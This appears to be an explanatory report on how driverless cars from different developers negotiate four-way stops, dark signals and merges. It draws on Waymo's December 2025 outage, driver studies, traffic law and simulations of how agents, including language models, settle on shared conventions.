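On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. California law treats a dark signal much like a four-way stop. Drivers must stop and may proceed with caution when it is safe, and in a tie the car on the left yields to the car on the right.

The one exception is a T-junction with dark signals, where a car on the road that ends must yield to a car on the road that continues. If the T-junction instead has stop signs on every approach, the ordinary tie-break applies, so a car coming out of the ending road goes ahead of one approaching from its left. If one driving system treats every dark signal as a four-way stop and another follows the statute exactly, both cars could go or both could wait. Waymo's public accounts of the power cut don't mention T-junctions.

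Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from the company's remote staff that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

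Some signals had failed by noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to depots because its own facilities had power cuts too. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and the remote staff fell behind, leaving cars waiting at dark intersections for replies. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back to depots.

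A queue like this can quickly become unmanageable. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up at 19 a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes. Each request is reasonable, but the backlog forms because hundreds of cars need help with the same problem on the same evening.

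Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of those stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made roughly three-quarters of the crossings without a long stop, but the failures were still enough to block streets.

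The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. The authority also reports that at least 63 stops ended with someone retrieving the car by hand.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one autonomous vehicle. Stopped Waymos blocked city transit vehicles in seven incidents, and one held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent most of that time on hold. The agency warns that its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports, so these counts are almost certainly too low. Reports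 peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which suggests that taking the cars off the road was also slow.

A four-way stop is especially vulnerable to a car that doesn't take its turn, because everyone else is waiting for the car that stopped first. They can't see that it is waiting for a message. Human drivers give it a few seconds and then go round. A second company's driving system might do the same, or it might keep to the order of arrival and wait too. The commission had asked whether other companies' cars stopped during the outage, but Waymo did not answer that question in its reply.

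The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. He was speculating, and wrote most of the piece before Waymo explained what happened, but his point about order seems right, because a remote worker who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell the third car in a line to go while the first is still waiting.

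Waymo's main remedy was to reduce its cars' requests for remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have an explanation for the dark signals and send fewer requests. It has also set up internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dead signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, telling a city hearing in March 2026 that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (Axios) reports that Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told a federal safety forum that the usual safeguard had been counterproductive, and that a car should be able to trust its own judgement and proceed in such conditions even without a reply.

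Only Waymo's cars receive the message about a blackout. A Zoox at the same intersection has to infer that the Waymo opposite has become more assertive since last winter.

An intersection with a dark signal doesn't always stay a four-way stop. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and an officer's gesture overrides the order of arrival. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, through a software update, partly because they had trouble at intersections that people were controlling manually. If one company's car follows the officer's gestures and another's still goes by order of arrival, a shared four-way-stop rule won't help them.

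### Cars that yield, insist or adapt

Filings and news reports can't show how a driver's behaviour depends on what the other car does. Yang and colleagues tested this with 50 licensed drivers from New York City, who wore virtual-reality headsets and used a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove through an intersection without traffic lights 12 times and met an automated car there. Both roads had yield signs, not stop signs. The automated car matched the driver's speed on the approach so that the two would arrive at about the same time, and then behaved in one of three ways:

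- The never-yielding car simply carried on.
- The always-yielding car slowed down, crawled at a constant speed to the edge of the intersection, and then went.
- The contingent car used a neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers. It kept slowing down and re-checking until the network judged that it was time to go.

The analysis covers the 544 of 600 trials in which the driver noticed the other car. Drivers found the contingent car the most relaxing and the least stressful. On five-point scales, they rated it about half a point less stressful than the always-yielding car and about 0.8 points less stressful than the never-yielding car. The always-yielding car made drivers about 0.4 points more hesitant than either of the others, which scored nearly the same. One participant said the never-yielding car at least made it easy to know who should give way.

 

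The always-yielding car didn't stop and wave anyone through. It crept towards the intersection at a steady low speed, and drivers couldn't tell whether it would keep going. One called it "pushy aggressive", because some people inch ahead like that to hurry others along. The experiment is therefore better evidence that inching forward is an unclear signal of intent than that drivers dislike courtesy. Another participant was reminded of meeting Waymos in San Francisco, where both cars would stop and wait for each other for up to 30 seconds.

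In interviews afterwards, 46 of the 50 drivers said they consider the order of arrival when deciding whether to yield, and 36 said they consider which way the other car is turning. Only four mentioned yielding to the car on the right. A majority believed that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, whichever direction it comes from, but the law does not give it that priority when the two cars are at right angles.

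That belief could make two driving systems conflict. Suppose two cars arrive together, and the one on the right wants to turn left while the one on the left is going straight. A system that follows the statute gives priority to the turning car, while one that has learned the drivers' belief gives it to the car going straight. If each car has a different system, both go or both wait, depending on which car has which.

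What drivers say may differ from what they do, and a later paper makes it possible to check. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, reanalysed the same experiment and published counts of who went first. Adding up their counts, the human went first in 10 of 195 trials with the never-yielding car, 116 of 200 with the contingent car and 151 of 199 with the always-yielding one. The contingent trials are the most interesting, because there both sides could adjust:

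| Layout, contingent car only | Human went first when on the left | Human went first when on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 7 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Both turn left | 10 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Car on the right turns left, other goes straight | 17 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

When both cars were making the same movement, the one on the right usually went first, as the law requires, although hardly any driver had named that rule. This advantage disappeared when the car on the right was turning left, as one would expect if the drivers' belief about turning favored the other car. The numbers are small, and the two columns come from different people. The first row may also reflect distance, because where people drive on the right, a car coming from the right has less far to go before the two paths cross and so tends to get there first even if neither driver is following a rule.

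The paper's main purpose was to estimate a response map, a formula that predicts what the driver does from where both cars have just been:

*u* = *w*ₕ · *x*ₕ + *w*ₐ · *x*ₐ + *b*

Here *u* is the human driver's acceleration or braking on a scale from −1 to 1, and *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the recent positions of the human's car and the automated car. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from fitting the data. The positions cover three seconds and end half a second before the action, to allow for reaction time. Broaddus and colleagues fitted separate maps for each layout, type of car and order of crossing.

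The maps differ between types of car. In one layout where both cars turned left and the automated car went first, drivers braked as the always-yielding or contingent car came near, but accelerated behind the never-yielding one because it would soon be out of the way. When the cars faced each other and both turned left, drivers facing the always-yielding car started to accelerate early and then had to brake and wait. The paper stresses that the mean squared error was below 1 for every map, out of a possible 4, but this is weak evidence of a good fit, because a formula that always predicted no acceleration could never do worse than 1. The counts of who went first are better evidence that people adapt to the type of car they meet. Drivers did nearly all the adapting when they met the never-yielding car, so if two cars of that type met, neither could rely on the other to adapt.

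### Waymo and Lyft at all-way stops

Two developers have released real driving data, but the data don't cover meetings between their cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses public recordings from Waymo in six American cities and from Lyft's former self-driving unit in Palo Alto. The team, at Delft University of Technology, selected intersections with stop signs on every approach, then looked for pairs of cars that passed the same point less than ten seconds apart, where at least one had changed speed by more than 3 metres per second.

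This gave 1,185 encounters in which the cars' paths crossed. The gap in the table is the time between the first car leaving the crossing point and the second reaching it.

| Crossing paths | Waymo data | Lyft data |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car went first | 149 of 291 (51%) | 62 of 155 (40%) |
| Average gap, automated car second | 5.33 s | 7.35 s |
| Average gap, human after human | 4.08 s | 4.68 s |
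| Average gap, human after automated car | 3.83 s | 3.85 s |

The two companies' cars yielded differently. When a Waymo went second, it left a gap about 1.3 seconds longer than local human drivers left each other, and a Lyft left one about 2.7 seconds longer. Lyft's true figure may be higher, because the study excluded gaps of ten seconds or more. The share of encounters in which each car went first suggests the same difference, but it is weaker evidence because it also depends on which car arrived first.

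Rahmani and colleagues also estimated, moment by moment, which car would reach the crossing point first if both kept their speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft had more often been on course to arrive second, so some of them had probably taken a turn that wasn't theirs. With Waymos, the pattern looked much like ordinary human driving. Lyft's cars also pulled away from a stop more gently, with a slight hesitation partway through.

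The recordings come from different cities, and Lyft stopped developing its own driving system in 2021, so the figures don't describe either company's cars today. They do show that two developers' cars can behave noticeably differently at stop signs under the same rule.

If a bolder car and a more cautious one met in a real tie, the difference between them would probably help, because the bolder car would tend to go and the cautious one to wait. The difference could do harm when it was the cautious car's turn. A Waymo that had learned to predict human timing might treat a cautious Lyft's long pause as yielding, and start to cross just as the Lyft finally moved.

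## Merging among human drivers

A merge gives drivers less time than a four-way stop, because both cars are moving and one of them is running out of lane. It is also less symmetrical, because the merging driver usually has to wait. Wisconsin law requires drivers to stay in their lane until they are certain they have enough space, according to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Practice safe merging techniques to prevent crashes* (2025). In heavy traffic, though, there may never be enough space unless a driver in the other lane makes room.

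### How a merge works

Take a car that enters a 200-metre acceleration lane at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), next to freeway traffic doing 30 (about 67 mph). Its driver has to do four things, partly at the same time:

1. Choose a gap. At a steady acceleration, the car takes 8 seconds to reach the end of the lane at the speed of the traffic. The traffic covers 240 metres in that time and the car covers 200, so the driver should aim for the gap that is now 40 metres behind.
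2. Match speed. This takes an acceleration of 1.25 metres per second squared, which is easy for a modern car. A driver who enters more slowly makes the car behind brake.
3. Signal. The driver turns on the indicator and moves towards the line.
4. Watch the driver behind the gap, who can open it or close it. If that driver slows by 2 metres per second for five seconds, the gap grows by 10 metres. If they speed up by the same amount, it shrinks by 10 metres.

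When a 5-metre car enters the middle of a 60-metre gap, it has 27.5 metres in front and behind, which is less than a second of travel at this speed. The safe following distance a developer builds into its system therefore affects which gaps the car can use without help.

Hesitation causes more trouble here than on a narrow street. If the car stops at the end of the lane and then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the traffic behind gains 225 metres on it before it reaches their speed. It therefore needs a gap of well over seven seconds, or a driver behind who is willing to brake.

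### Signals that drivers give by moving

Drivers negotiate merges mostly with their cars, through gaps, speed, position, indicators and stopping. A driver who slows to open a gap is offering it to the merging driver. A driver who moves up to the line with the indicator on is asking to enter, and one who speeds up to close the gap is refusing. These signals can be ambiguous, since a driver may slow to make room or because of brake lights ahead.

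Germany's traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires some of this signalling. At junctions, a driver who has to give way must show in good time that they will do so by how they drive, especially by keeping to a moderate speed. Drivers must also give up their priority when the traffic situation requires it, but others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with the driver who gives way. It is unclear what would count as an understanding between two driving systems that exchange no messages.

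The gap between vehicles can affect other drivers even when nobody means it as a signal. According to *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, drivers' willingness to merge among automated trucks travelling close together depends on the distance between the trucks. Drivers near such trucks may also shorten their own following distance. If so, people and automated vehicles pick up driving habits from each other.

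### Zipper merging and early merging

When a lane closes and traffic backs up, drivers can use both lanes up to the closure and then take turns. Engineers call this a zipper merge. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Zipper merge* recommends it for heavy, slow traffic and says it can shorten the queue by as much as 40%. When traffic is moving at highway speed, the department advises drivers to move over sooner.

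The zipper merge shortens the queue mostly by filling both lanes. If each car takes up 8 metres, 100 cars fill 800 metres of one lane but only 400 metres of two. The open lane past the closure still limits how many cars get through. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Late Merge … the Zipper System* accordingly states that travel time seems to stay about the same, although it describes the zipper as much safer. *The Zipper Merge* (2014) cites studies that found traffic flow up to 15% better, so the effect on delay probably depends on the site.

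Many drivers expect early merging. In a car dealer's survey reported in Auto Express' *7 in 10 drivers make the same mistake when merging in-turn*, 68% of British motorists said they leave a closing lane as soon as they see a "merge in turn" sign, partly out of politeness. People who merge late can look as if they are cutting the line, according to Safe Home Alabama's study summary, *Evaluation of Lane Reduction and Late Merge Signing*. Yet the Highway Code recommends merging in turn at very low speeds, as RAC's *Is last-minute merging right?* points out.

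Both habits are conventions in Lewis's sense, or close to it. Where everyone merges early, a driver who stays in the closing lane seems rude and may not be let in. A driver who moves over early while everyone else uses both lanes gets overtaken. Minnesota started putting up "Take Turns Merging" signs on part of Interstate 35 in 2009 and expected habits to change slowly. In 2026, AARP, the American association for older people, was still explaining to its readers why late merging is not cheating, and it cited a 2024 federally sponsored study in which electronic signs encouraged drivers to take turns.

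Some places require zipper merging by law. Utah requires it at a congested merge point and treats a violation as an infraction, according to FindLaw's *Right-of-way--Zipper merge*. Zipper rules differ on who goes first. Under the German rule published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, each merging car enters behind a car already in the continuing lane, so the continuing lane goes first. A 2021 bill in the North Carolina General Assembly would have drivers alternate "beginning with the right-most vehicle". If the right lane ends, the merging car would therefore go first, the opposite of the German order.

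Once the first pair of drivers has settled who goes first, later drivers can continue the pattern, so the hard part is the start of the queue. Austria's Supreme Court has addressed this in two rulings. OGH (2004) requires lines of traffic before the zipper rule applies, though two vehicles in each lane are enough. A 2006 decision added that a different rule governs single cars and the first car in each line.

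Because drivers' habits differ from the written rules, a driving system's merging behaviour depends on which it follows. A system that imitates British drivers would probably learn to move over early, while one that follows the Highway Code would stay in its lane until the merge point. Neither system would be badly designed, but each would sometimes wrongly predict when the other will merge.

### Planning for a driver who reacts

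The simplest planner predicts where the other cars will go, then looks for a path between them. In dense traffic it may find every gap too small and wait indefinitely. Something like this may have happened in 2018, when a Waymo missed several chances to join a highway and then rerouted to an exit. The Truth About Cars' *Thwarted on the On-ramp* (2018) relayed the incident from a social-media post whose writer was only guessing that defensive programming was the cause.

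Human drivers merge in dense traffic because they expect others to react. Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built that expectation into the planner. They estimated a reward function for human drivers from examples of their driving, then assumed that the human would choose the best response to whatever the automated car did. With *u*ᵣ for the automated car's actions and *u*ₕ for the human's, the method has two steps:

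*u*ₕ\*(*u*ᵣ) = the *u*ₕ that maximises *R*ₕ(*u*ᵣ, *u*ₕ)

chosen plan = the *u*ᵣ that maximises *R*ᵣ(*u*ᵣ, *u*ₕ\*(*u*ᵣ))

The car predicts how the human will react to each possible plan and picks the plan with the best result given that reaction. It carries out the start of the plan, then recalculates. When the researchers rewarded the car for getting a human driver through an intersection first, it backed up slightly, which worked as an invitation to go first.

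The go-or-wait game shows why this matters at a merge. Suppose a planner treats the other driver's behaviour as fixed and predicts a 60% chance that the driver will keep the gap closed. With the earlier payoffs, going is worth 3 − 13 × 0.6 = −4.8 and waiting is worth 1.2, so the car waits. Suppose a second planner predicts that moving towards the line will lower this chance to 10%. Going is then worth 1.7, and the car merges.

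Newer systems, such as the contingent car that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025, tend to learn reactions from data instead of assuming that people maximise a reward. However, recordings can be misleading about what causes a driver to make room. Suppose the driver behind made room in 95 of 100 recorded merges. In many of those cases, the driver may have made room first, and the other car pulled in because of it. A planner that assumes pulling in causes drivers to make room 95% of the time will pull in far too boldly in front of drivers who have not made room. Developers can test for this error in simulation by having the car try merges that people rarely attempted, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers react.

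### Whether people exploit cars that yield

Drivers have a reason to cut in front of a car that always makes room. In *Autonomous Vehicle Interactions with Other Road Users*, Heymann and Degani make this argument mainly about pedestrians, who they think will quickly learn that stepping in front of a risk-averse car is "a sure winner". They also mention drivers who squeeze into a packed lane, and warn that two such drivers can end up in a deadlock or a crash.

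If each car that merges ahead adds two seconds, a robotaxi that lets in 30 cars from a closing lane delays itself and everyone behind it by a minute. A zipper merge would limit it to one car. Heymann and Degani propose a different limit, in which each car in the through lane chooses at random whether to let the waiting car in, and signals permission if it does. If the chance is one half, the waiting car needs to ask two cars on average, and the first five will all refuse about 3% of the time.

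The evidence that people exploit cautious cars is weaker than the argument that they will. In the virtual-reality experiment described earlier, drivers usually went ahead of the always-yielding car, but accepting a turn that another car gives up is not exploitation. Drivers also met each type of car only about four times, which gave them little chance to form a habit.

A better test would check whether people treat a car worse because they know it is automated or have encountered it before. A SWOV fact sheet comes closer, describing research on a self-driving shuttle. Cyclists who had dealt with the shuttle felt more positive about it but were less inclined to yield to it. SWOV gives no figures and stresses that research is limited. It also reports, however, that pedestrians and cyclists seem to cross more cautiously in front of a self-driving vehicle than in front of a conventional one,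 which suggests the opposite effect.

In Palo Alto, people seem to have gone ahead when it was a Lyft car's turn. This also fits the worry about exploitation, but Lyft's cars were slow to start, which could explain it even if nobody meant to take advantage. Exploitation therefore seems plausible, especially by people who meet the same fleet every day, but it is unclear how often it happens at merges.

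### How Waymo and Tesla made their cars more assertive

Waymo had its own reasons to make its cars less passive. Waymo (2023) described using insights from human drivers and machine learning to make its driving "smooth and human-like". By June 2025, some Waymos were starting to roll at crosswalks before a pedestrian had completely cleared the road, according to SFist's *It's not your imagination* (2025).

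Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed the change that December. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes him as saying that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", which was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco. His reason was that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One driver told Bindley about two Waymos that changed lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel, where she had never seen anyone do so.

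These are anecdotes and statements of intent, and Waymo has not published how often its cars now take gaps they would once have skipped. The change may also be uneven. Ludwick said Waymos now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, but less than a year later 23 of them queued behind a van on Brannan Street.

Tesla lets the person in the driver's seat choose. Its manual page, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, covers cars that people own and must supervise, not the Cybercab, and defines five speed profiles:

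| Profile | Tesla's description, in brief |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Earlier versions had three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, according to Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6*. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.16*, still describe profiles as more or less "assertive", with a higher maximum speed for the more assertive ones. None of the manual's five definitions mentions how small a gap the car will accept or whether it lets others in. Even so, two identical Teslas may respond differently to the same request if their profiles differ, and other drivers and driving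 systems cannot see which profile is on.

Freeways posed a greater risk for Waymo because a car can't safely stop there while it plans its next move. According to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), the company began offering freeway rides to some passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles that November. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that Waymo had already run freeway trips for employees and their guests for more than a year, and that co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called the task "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master". Freeway service eventually reached five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

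Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began restoring them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because three had entered a construction closure on Route 101 and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, and they were still paused on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

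Regulators did not cite merging, but drivers often need to zipper merge at roadworks, and a car has to recognise that a lane is closed before it can take turns merging out of it. In its announcement, Waymo credits its cars with handling "highway dynamics" over millions of miles, but gives no figures for merges.

### When two developers' cars merge

Herger argues that developers trained robotaxis to handle erratic human drivers, and that the cars now meet other robotaxis that are erratic in a different way. No published account seems to describe a merge between two companies' driverless cars. The closest case is a disputed lane change involving Google and Delphi test cars in 2015, so the outcomes below are inferred.

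The most common encounter between automated cars from different manufacturers is probably between a Waymo and a privately owned Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised). If the two are side by side at the same speed and one is in a lane that ends, the Waymo would presumably treat the Tesla as a human-driven car, because it would have little way to detect that software was driving it.

If both cars are assertive, each expects the other to back off, because human drivers usually have. Both keep their speed or accelerate, and they stay side by side. Planners like those Sadigh and colleagues designed could make this worse, since each would choose its move first and count on the other to respond. Unlike on a narrow street, the road determines which car yields, because the merging car runs out of lane and must brake, probably late and hard. The cars would crash only if that braking failed.

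Two deferential cars have the opposite problem. Both slow down, the through car to open a gap in front of it and the merging car to slip in behind. If both brake at 1 metre per second squared from 15 metres per second, after five seconds they are still level, both travelling at 10 metres per second, and the cars behind them are braking too. In a queue, this would end as an ordinary standoff, but on a freeway, two cars that slow for no visible reason endanger the traffic behind them.

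An assertive car and a deferential one should usually manage well, whichever of them has to merge. But a deferential car merging into a stream of assertive ones may reach the end of its lane and stop, and then need that seven-second gap.

A zipper rule would help in slow traffic if both systems agree on when it applies. If one developer's cars start taking turns below 30 mph and the other's below 20, then at 25 mph one car could try to take its turn while the other doesn't let it in.

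Tuning against human drivers could also push fleets towards the assertive pairing. Suppose 5% of the drivers a car meets insist on going. Under the payoffs of the go-or-wait game, a car that always goes averages 2.35 and one that always waits averages 0.1, so a developer has good reason to make its cars bolder. At 20%, the two do equally well. At 30%, the car that always goes averages −0.9 and the one that always waits averages 0.6. The real threshold depends on how severe the clashes are, but a bold setting that works well among obliging humans could work badly once another company has chosen it too.

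Developers would then have reason to make their cars less assertive, though not necessarily both of them. If one company's cars kept going and the other's learned to wait for them, neither company would gain by changing its cars' behavior alone. This would be a convention between the fleets, though passengers in the cars that wait might dislike it.

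## Experiments in which populations of agents settle on a shared rule

Two fleets could arrive at a convention like that without either company choosing it. Economists and computer scientists have studied how this happens, mostly with simulated drivers, called agents, that meet in pairs and adjust to what they have seen. None of the experiments described here used real driving systems, so how well their results apply to robotaxis depends on how closely a few large fleets resemble many agents learning separately.

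### How a rule can arise from a few precedents

Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, explains conventions as the product of many accumulated precedents, and uses the history of driving sides in Europe as an illustration. The economist had published a mathematical model of the process three years earlier, and it asks very little of the drivers:

1. Two drivers from a large population meet.
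2. Each hears about a few recent encounters, picked at random from those that people still remember.
3. Each chooses the action that would do best against what they heard about.
4. Now and then, a driver makes a mistake and does something else.
5. The new encounter joins the record and the oldest one drops out.

Suppose drivers have to keep left or right, and people remember the last four encounters. Each driver hears about two of them, keeps to whichever side was more common in those two, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. At the start, three of the four encounters had one driver on each side. In the latest one, both drivers happened to keep right.

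There are six ways to pick two encounters out of four. Three include the latest encounter, and a driver who hears about it keeps right. The other three produce a tie, which leaves the driver with an even chance of keeping right. Each driver therefore keeps right with a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%. The table shows how the record changes if both drivers keep right each time.

| Last four encounters, oldest first | One driver keeps right | Both keep right |
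|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mixed, mixed, right | 75% | 56% |
| Mixed, mixed, right, right | 92% | 84% |
| Mixed, right, right, right | 100% | 100% |

By the third row, any two encounters include at least one in which both drivers kept right, so everyone keeps right from then on. The population has about a 47% chance of reaching this state directly. Otherwise it takes longer and may end up on the left, but it always settles on one side eventually.

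Now suppose each driver makes a mistake one time in a hundred. If one driver keeps left by mistake, most drivers in any sample will still have kept right, and drivers forget the mistake after four more encounters. But if both drivers in an encounter keep left by mistake, which happens once in 10,000 encounters, each of the next two drivers has a one-in-four chance of keeping left. The population can then shift to keeping left without any more mistakes, though it will usually return to keeping right.

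Longer memories make a switch much rarer. If people remember 20 encounters and each driver hears about ten of them, it takes at least ten mistakes to produce even a tie. The chance of at least ten mistakes in any 20 encounters is less than one in a hundred billion.

Mistakes also favour some conventions over others. Suppose two drivers get 3 each if they both follow rule A, 2 each if they both follow rule B, and nothing if they follow different rules. A driver used to A has reason to switch only if at least 60% of the choices they hear about followed B, while a driver used to B needs only 40% to have followed A. If each driver hears about ten choices, leaving A takes six mistakes and leaving B takes four. If one choice in a hundred is a mistake, the population leaves A roughly 10,000 times less often than it leaves B, so it follows A nearly all the time. As Bokrantz explains in an essay on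 the model, Young calls a state stochastically stable if it keeps a positive probability as the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

### Simulated drivers that learn by trial and error

In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), Sen and Airiau studied agents that, unlike Young's drivers, learn only from their own encounters, against opponents that keep changing. According to *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022), Sen and Airiau's agents learned which side of the road to drive on and who yields when two cars reach an intersection at once. In the yielding game, an agent learns separately what to do when the other car is on its left and when it is on its right. A population can therefore settle on the American tie-break for four-way stops, which is to yield to the car on the right, or on the opposite rule of yielding to the car on the left.

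*Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) extends the left-or-right game, using 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid. Two agents that choose the same side score 4 each, and two that choose different sides lose 1 each. Choosing at random gives an average of 1.5. The researchers considered a norm to have emerged once the average reached 3.5, which means that agents match in nine encounters out of ten. The average could hardly go higher, because some of the agents keep trying a random side one time in ten.

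The experiments compared three ways of learning. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. WoLF-PHC shifts the probability of each action gradually, and faster when the agent is doing badly. Fictitious play counts opponents' past actions and picks the best response to that record.

| Learning methods in the population | Approximate rounds until a norm emerged |
|---|---|
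| Q-learning only | 100 |
| WoLF-PHC only | 1,000 |
| Fictitious play only | 50,000 |
| Q-learning and one of the others | 500 |
| WoLF-PHC and fictitious play | 2,000 |

Every mixture reached a norm, so agents can learn in different ways and still settle on the same rule. But the slowest method took 500 times as long as the fastest in the same game with the same payoffs. In *Emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz had shown that a simpler method also works in some games. If each agent repeats whatever has earned it the most in total, the agents are sure to reach a convention eventually.

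In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau report that agents that met only their four nearest neighbours settled on a norm faster than agents that met everyone. This surprised them, because they had thought that rival norms might form in different parts of the grid. They also recount Sen and Airiau's earlier finding that two groups that rarely meet can settle on different norms. Later simulations by the same research group also produced stable local conventions on networks in which a few agents have far more links than the rest. Human drivers in two distant cities are a bit like two groups that rarely meet. A robotaxi company that runs the same software in both cities links them, which should make local differences less likely.

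Some of the 225 agents did not learn and always drove on the same side. One agent that always drove on the right did not make the norm form faster, but four such agents did, although they made up less than 2% of the population. When one agent always drove on the right and another always drove on the left, the rest still settled on a single side, choosing left and right about equally often. The agents that did not learn were present from the start, before the others had formed any habits.

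### Language models that agree on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested how a convention forms and what it takes to overturn one. Their agents, large language models like those behind chatbots, played a naming game. In each encounter, two agents each chose a letter from the same list without communicating. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters and wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

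With 24 agents and ten letters, every model tested except Llama 2, the oldest of the four, settled on one letter by about round 15. Populations of 200 needed about as many rounds. Agents usually kept using a letter that had produced a match. In one test of Llama 3.1 with two letters, an agent that matched in its first encounter used the same letter again 99.4% of the time, and one that failed switched 97.3% of the time.

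M won all 40 runs, even though Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose it over Q 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. The bias appeared once agents had past attempts to remember. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias. Similarly, a developer that tests one car at a time may be unable to predict which habits a fleet will develop.

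Ashery and colleagues then started populations that already agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to overturn the convention. The "stronger" letter is the one that populations tend to settle on when they start without a convention.

| Model (agents in population) | To overturn the weaker letter | To overturn the stronger letter |
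|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (48) | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 (24) | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24) | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 (24) | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter on their own. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with a larger population and a shorter memory, so they can't safely be compared closely with the rest. But the spread is wide enough to rule out a single tipping point for all software. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people that support a threshold of about 25%.

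Every population consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers left mixed populations for future work. The experiments therefore resemble one company's fleet more than a street shared by vehicles from three companies.

### How fleets differ from simulated populations

Robotaxi fleets don't match the assumptions behind these experiments very well.

| In most of the experiments | On the road |
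|---|---|
| Dozens or hundreds of agents learn separately | A few developers each change all their cars together |
| Agents meet other learning agents all the time | Most encounters are with human drivers |
| An agent can adjust after every encounter | A fleet changes when its developer releases new software |
| The competing rules pay equally well | Some rules suit a street, or a company, better than others |

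A fleet learns through the cycle described earlier, in which a company uses poor driving in its logs to create training data and then releases new software. A competitor's cars can encounter the new behaviour only after that release, and the competitor must then complete its own cycle to respond.

Companies can respond to each other's driving behavior only when they release new software. If one round of the simulation corresponded to one monthly release, even the Q-learning agents would need more than eight years to settle. This overestimates the time, because each release can draw on thousands of encounters.

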